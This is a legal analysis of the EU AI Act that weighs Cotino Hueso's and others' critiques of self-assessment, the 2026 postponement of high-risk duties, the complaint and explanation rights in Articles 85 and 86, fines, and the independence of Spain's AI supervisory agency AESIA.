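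Smuha and Yeung doubt that harmonised standards will limit this discretion much. Industry has traditionally dominated the bodies that write standards, and most of their experts are engineers and computer scientists with little training in fundamental rights. The rules of CENELEC, one of these bodies, call for objectively verifiable requirements and test methods. A laboratory can measure a chemical in a toy, but whether a system violates someone's right to equal treatment depends on the circumstances and on legal argument. They also expect the fundamental rights impact assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, because deployers will be able to complete it with an automated questionnaire.

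Their evidence comes from other products. They cite Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, who found that over two years toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. They also cite the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the implants after auditing the company's quality system, without having to inspect the implants themselves.

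Neither example is conclusive. The number of recalls depends on how hard the authorities look as well as on how many unsafe toys reach the shops. The implant scandal was a failure of outside certification, so it gives little reason to think notified bodies would do better than providers, though it does give a good reason to inspect products as well as paperwork.

The best defence of internal assessment is that authorities can review and overrule the provider's judgment. They can demand the provider's documentation and training data and, in exceptional cases, the source code. If a provider has wrongly claimed an exemption, they can make it comply with the high-risk rules, and they can fine it if it claimed the exemption to evade those rules. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, requires authorities to check products on an adequate scale and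 lets them open investigations on their own initiative. Smuha and Yeung therefore describe the authorities' powers too narrowly when they write that an authority cannot evaluate a system until it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk. Cotino mentions that the Commission can also require outside assessment for more Annex III uses without a new law.

This defence works for faults that an inspector can measure, such as a ranking tool that misreads foreign diplomas. Smuha and Yeung are right that it works less well for deciding how much risk of discrimination is acceptable, because the authority has no clearer standard than the provider had. Anti-discrimination law still binds the employer whatever the provider concluded, but a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before using it.

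### The timetable

The defence also depends on authorities being ready to inspect. In 2026 lawmakers cited delays in creating national authorities and producing standards as reasons to postpone the high-risk duties.

| Systems | Original date | Date under the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

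De la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the Commission expected the delay to reduce burdens on companies and avoid legal uncertainty while the standards were unfinished. This reasoning has some merit, since a provider that assesses itself without standards has to guess what many of the requirements mean. But people applying for jobs, benefits, credit or residence permits have to wait another 16 months for the Annex III safeguards. Anabel Arias of the Spanish consumer federation CECU told de la Serna that the Act regulates technology and, unlike the GDPR, is not a framework for protecting rights.

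Cotino had already complained in 2024 about slow application, writing that the duties would bind the public sector fully only after six years, "no more and no less". That is too broad, because the 2 August 2030 deadline is for systems intended for public authorities that were on the market or in use before the high-risk rules began to apply. A council that buys a newly launched system after that point gets no extension. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, still lists the 2030 deadline after the amendments, so the postponement has shortened the extra time for older Annex III systems from four years to two years and eight months.

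Older systems in the private sector have no final deadline and come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the European Union regulation, one lawful sale before the cut-off protects every later copy of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that first sells its ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. This will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining the tool on new data as a significant change.

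## Rights of affected people and the independence of supervisors

Cotino Hueso's central criticism of the Act is that it does little for people affected by AI systems they don't control. For example, a job applicant whom a ranking tool places 380th out of 400 has no contract with the vendor and no influence over how the employer uses the tool. Cotino Hueso writes that the Act concentrates on makers and professional users, and he repeats the complaint that affected people "are not even mentioned in the text".

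That complaint is out of date, as his own footnote shows. Article 2 of the final Act applies it to affected people in the Union, although Article 3 doesn't define them, and Article 86 expressly gives them a right. The complaint does fit the Commission's 2021 proposal, in which "user" meant the company or authority operating the system, and people affected by the system had no remedy. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called this a blind spot in their joint opinion of June 2021.

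In January 2023, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, defined an "AI subject" in its draft convention on AI. Cotino Hueso (2023), in *O Convenio sobre intelixencia artificial, dereitos humanos, democracia e Estado de dereito*, thinks this influenced the European Parliament, whose June 2023 amendments to the AI Act defined "affected person" to include groups.

Parliament also proposed remedies modelled on the GDPR. People could complain to a national authority, which would have to report on progress and the outcome, and they could take the authority to court if it did not respond. They could also demand an explanation of certain decisions. In the final negotiations, the negotiators kept weaker versions of the rights to complain and to get an explanation, but dropped the definition and the right to go to court. By then the convention's drafters had also dropped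 their "AI subject", which Cotino found ironic.

### Complaints under Article 85

Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be the person harmed, so a trade union or a rival vendor could report the ranking tool. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The Act does not oblige it to open a case or to tell the complainant its decision. Cotino Hueso therefore describes the right as a request that the authority may consider in later investigations, and contrasts it with the complaint under Article 77 of the GDPR.

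| | AI Act complaint | GDPR complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Any person or organisation | The person whose data are at issue, or a non-profit body acting for them |
| About what | Any breach of the Act | Unlawful processing of that person's data |
| What the authority must do | Take the complaint into account | Investigate as far as appropriate and report progress and outcome |
| If the authority stays silent | No specific remedy in the Act | Court action after three months |
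| Compensation | No right in the Act | A right to claim it from the organisation responsible |

A GDPR complaint gives the complainant a decision to challenge, though it does not guarantee a fine or any other particular measure. Article 85 of the AI Act leaves other remedies open, so a complainant might still be able to go to court under national law. In Spain that would be difficult. According to the preamble to the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026), a government bill that lapsed in October 2026, a complaint would help authorities detect breaches but would not by itself make the complainant a party to penalty proceedings. Someone who is not a party normally cannot see the file or argue the case.

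Cotino takes two points about these remedies from Aurelio López-Tarruella, a specialist in private international law who wrote the 2024 treatise's chapter on them. López-Tarruella considers the provisions closer to good intentions than to concrete measures. He also warns that complaints may get stuck because Article 74 divides surveillance among so many authorities. For example, a complaint about a bank's credit scoring normally goes to the financial supervisor, while one about software in a lift goes to the authority for lifts. The Spanish bill would have dealt with the second problem by creating a single window for complaints at AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. People would not have had to find the right authority themselves, but they would have had no more control over what happened after they complained.

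### Explanations under Article 86

Article 86 lets people require the deployer of an AI system to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer has based the decision on output from an Annex III high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

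The rejected applicant could therefore ask the employer for the main reasons for the rejection and how much the ranking counted. Article 86 does not entitle them to the source code, other candidates' scores or a new decision. Parliament's version would have covered every high-risk system and included the input data in the explanation. Under the final text, a patient cannot use Article 86 to ask about a medical device that is high-risk only because of the law on medical devices.

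Cotino Hueso writes that explanations to individuals must follow the procedures in Article 22 of the GDPR, which blurs an important difference between that article and Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 22 concerns decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers a recruiter who reads an AI system's ranking of candidates and then chooses. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so most of its practical value is in decisions like the recruiter's, where a person uses a system's output. The difference narrowed in December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

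López-Tarruella's phrase about good intentions is too harsh for a right that specifies who owes the explanation and what it must contain, but he has a point about enforcement. Article 99 sets specific maximum fines for breaches of many duties, but not for refusing an explanation, so any penalty depends on national law. The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules probably also delays the right in practice, since it applies only to high-risk systems.

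Spanish employment law has moved faster. González Senosiain (2026), in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*, reports that a rule in force since 5 October requires companies to explain in writing the algorithms used in decisions about each person's employment.

Neither article does much about the collective harm that concerned Cotino in 2022. Article 110, a less visible provision, does more. It adds the Act to the EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, so one case can cover many people. Cotino does not mention this provision in his discussion of rights in the guide. It would help bank customers more than job applicants, who do not normally count as consumers.

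### The case for a law based on rights

Some critics think better remedies would not be enough. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, written with Alessia Zornetta for the UCLA Law Review, Leufer and Hidvegi argue that the EU's move away from the GDPR's rights-based approach undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. Leufer works for the digital rights organisation Access Now, as Hidvegi did until 2024.

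The difference matters most for systems outside the high-risk list. Suppose a letting agency uses a program to predict which applicants will complain about repairs. Annex III does not cover that purpose, so a rejected applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR still gives the applicant a right to see their personal data and have errors corrected, whatever the program's level of risk.

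But the tenant still has those GDPR rights, along with constitutional rights and the protection of anti-discrimination law, which is the main reply to Leufer and Hidvegi. The Spanish government relied on this reasoning in its bill. According to the preamble in the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, the Act defines market infringements, and people keep every remedy they have under other EU law. The preamble also cites a 2021 Spanish law that entitles workers' representatives to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

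This reply is convincing against any suggestion that the Act took rights away, but less so on whether people can use the rights they have. The evidence of discrimination is in the vendor's test results and the employer's logs, which the Act opens to authorities but not to applicants. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation and, if it is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system. An applicant may therefore get further by persuading such a body to act than by going to court alone.

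### The Council of Europe convention

Cotino Hueso's 2023 article on the Council of Europe's AI convention discusses the draft of 18 December 2023. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the final text on 17 May 2024.

He values the convention partly because it does not depend on the category of high-risk systems. States must provide for assessing and reducing the risks to human rights from AI in general, with measures proportionate to the risk, and this duty could cover the letting agency's program. The convention also turns ethical principles such as transparency and equality into legal ones. Cotino compares them with the GDPR's data protection principles, where breaching a principle is itself an infringement.

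The other attraction is the remedies in Article 14, which requires states to ensure that people can complain and can obtain enough information to contest decisions. Cotino welcomed safeguards that cover both fully automated decisions and human decisions that AI substantially informs. He also thought the draft took better account of groups, because it called for public consultation and for risk assessments that include the views of people whose rights are at stake.

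He says the convention has almost constitutional value. Once Spain is bound by a human rights treaty, Article 10.2 of its Constitution requires courts to interpret fundamental rights in line with that treaty. A judge could then use the convention to interpret a vague right, such as the one in Article 86 of the AI Act, generously.

Cotino acknowledges that the draft mentioned existing rights more than forty times but created hardly any new ones. Its provisions mostly required states to adopt "measures", and it relied on a conference of the parties and had no strong enforcement mechanism. He accepts that EU law already covers nearly everything in it, usually with stronger guarantees. EU members also apply EU rules in their relations with one another. He would even interpret the documentation duty as covering only systems that could significantly affect human rights.

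The final text adds further limits. Cotino had welcomed the draft for not wholly excluding national security, but the final Article 3 does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's main obligations or deal with the risks by other means. The vendor and the private employer in the recruitment example are both in this second group.

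The convention also needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. The EU signed it in September 2024, but a signature alone does not make its obligations binding. The Spanish bill's survey of international instruments, published in June 2026, mentions the convention's approval but no ratification. Without ratification, an applicant in Spain could cite the convention as guidance but not as binding law.

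### Fines

The maximum fines under Article 99 depend on the type of breach and the size of the company. The limit for large companies is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. Cotino Hueso gives the main figures correctly but also lists separate, lower percentages for smaller companies. Those percentages are not in the final Act but match the Council of the EU's negotiating position of December 2022.

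| Breach | Limits in Article 99 | Cotino's percentage for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | 3% |
| Main duties of providers, deployers and others | €15 million or 3% | 2% |
| Incorrect information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | 1% |

A company with a turnover of €10 million that used a banned system could therefore face a fine of up to €700,000, but a reader of the guide would expect a maximum of €300,000.

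Each member state decides how far fines apply to its public bodies. The Spanish bill provided for warnings and corrective measures instead of fines, with possible disciplinary action against individuals. Spain treats public bodies similarly under data protection law. This spares taxpayers the cost of fines, but it weakens deterrence in areas such as benefits and border control, where the people affected cannot choose another provider.

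### AESIA and the government

Spain created AESIA before the Act was final, and Cotino credits the country as a pioneer in the EU. In the guide, however, he calls the agency's independence questionable, and in his article on the convention he goes further and concludes that it fails the criteria in both the AI Act and the convention. Lawmakers could have made it an independent administrative authority but chose not to. Its 2023 statute provides for "full autonomy" and technical independence, but he points out that a secretary of state, a political appointee, presides over the agency and that its director answers to that person.

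The strength of this argument depends on the task. Article 70 requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Parliament had asked for complete independence, the GDPR's standard for data protection authorities, so AESIA's defenders can argue that the final wording allows some organisational link to a ministry as long as nobody interferes in cases. But Article 74 is stricter about policing, migration, justice and elections. In those areas, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence, which an agency under a secretary of state would struggle to meet.

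The 2026 bill assigned AI for border control, biometric identification and biometric categorisation to the AEPD, and AI in the courts to the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges. Financial and product supervisors kept their own sectors. AESIA received most of the rest, including AI used in elections and, going by the preamble's wording, police systems other than biometric ones. The Act requires the stricter kind of independence for supervisors of both of these uses.

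In *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD)* (2026), an ElHuffPost interview from 11 June, Cotino, by then president of the AEPD, objected that the bill did not rely enough on his agency. He also expected facial recognition to come to public spaces in Spain and said that it needed safeguards. These remarks are neither scholarship nor a formal act of the AEPD, and his agency stood to gain powers, but he had published his doubts about AESIA before he took the post.

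The government said in the preamble that it had chosen decentralised supervision so that each authority would have the expertise it needed, and had picked the AEPD for borders because the Act requires special independence there. It also proposed to change AESIA's legal form within six months of the law's approval. That might have answered Cotino's criticism, but the provision referred only to the public bodies in Article 84 of Law 40/2015, which include both independent authorities and agencies that answer to ministries. The change therefore did not guarantee that the secretary of state would give up the presidency.

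### The bill that lapsed

The government had approved a first draft in March 2025, when the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) announced that the draft would follow the urgent procedure. Ministers sent the bill to Congress on 26 May 2026. Parliament was still considering it when the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called a general election for 29 November. González Senosiain notes that the dissolution in October caused the AI bill to lapse. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counts 309 bills that lapsed in the same way, and explains that parliament can debate them again only if someone reintroduces them after the election.

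The loss of the bill leaves it unclear who can fine companies for breaching the Act. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that AESIA had held full power since August 2025 to impose penalties of up to €35 million. The Act's chapter on penalties did start to apply then, but it requires member states to lay down the detailed rules. Cotino wrote in 2024 that national legislation would have to define the offences precisely enough to satisfy the principle of legality, under which the state may punish only what the law has clearly prohibited. The government likewise stated in the bill's preamble that only a law could define offences, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. Until Spain passes such a law, a company that AESIA fines has strong grounds for challenging the penalty.
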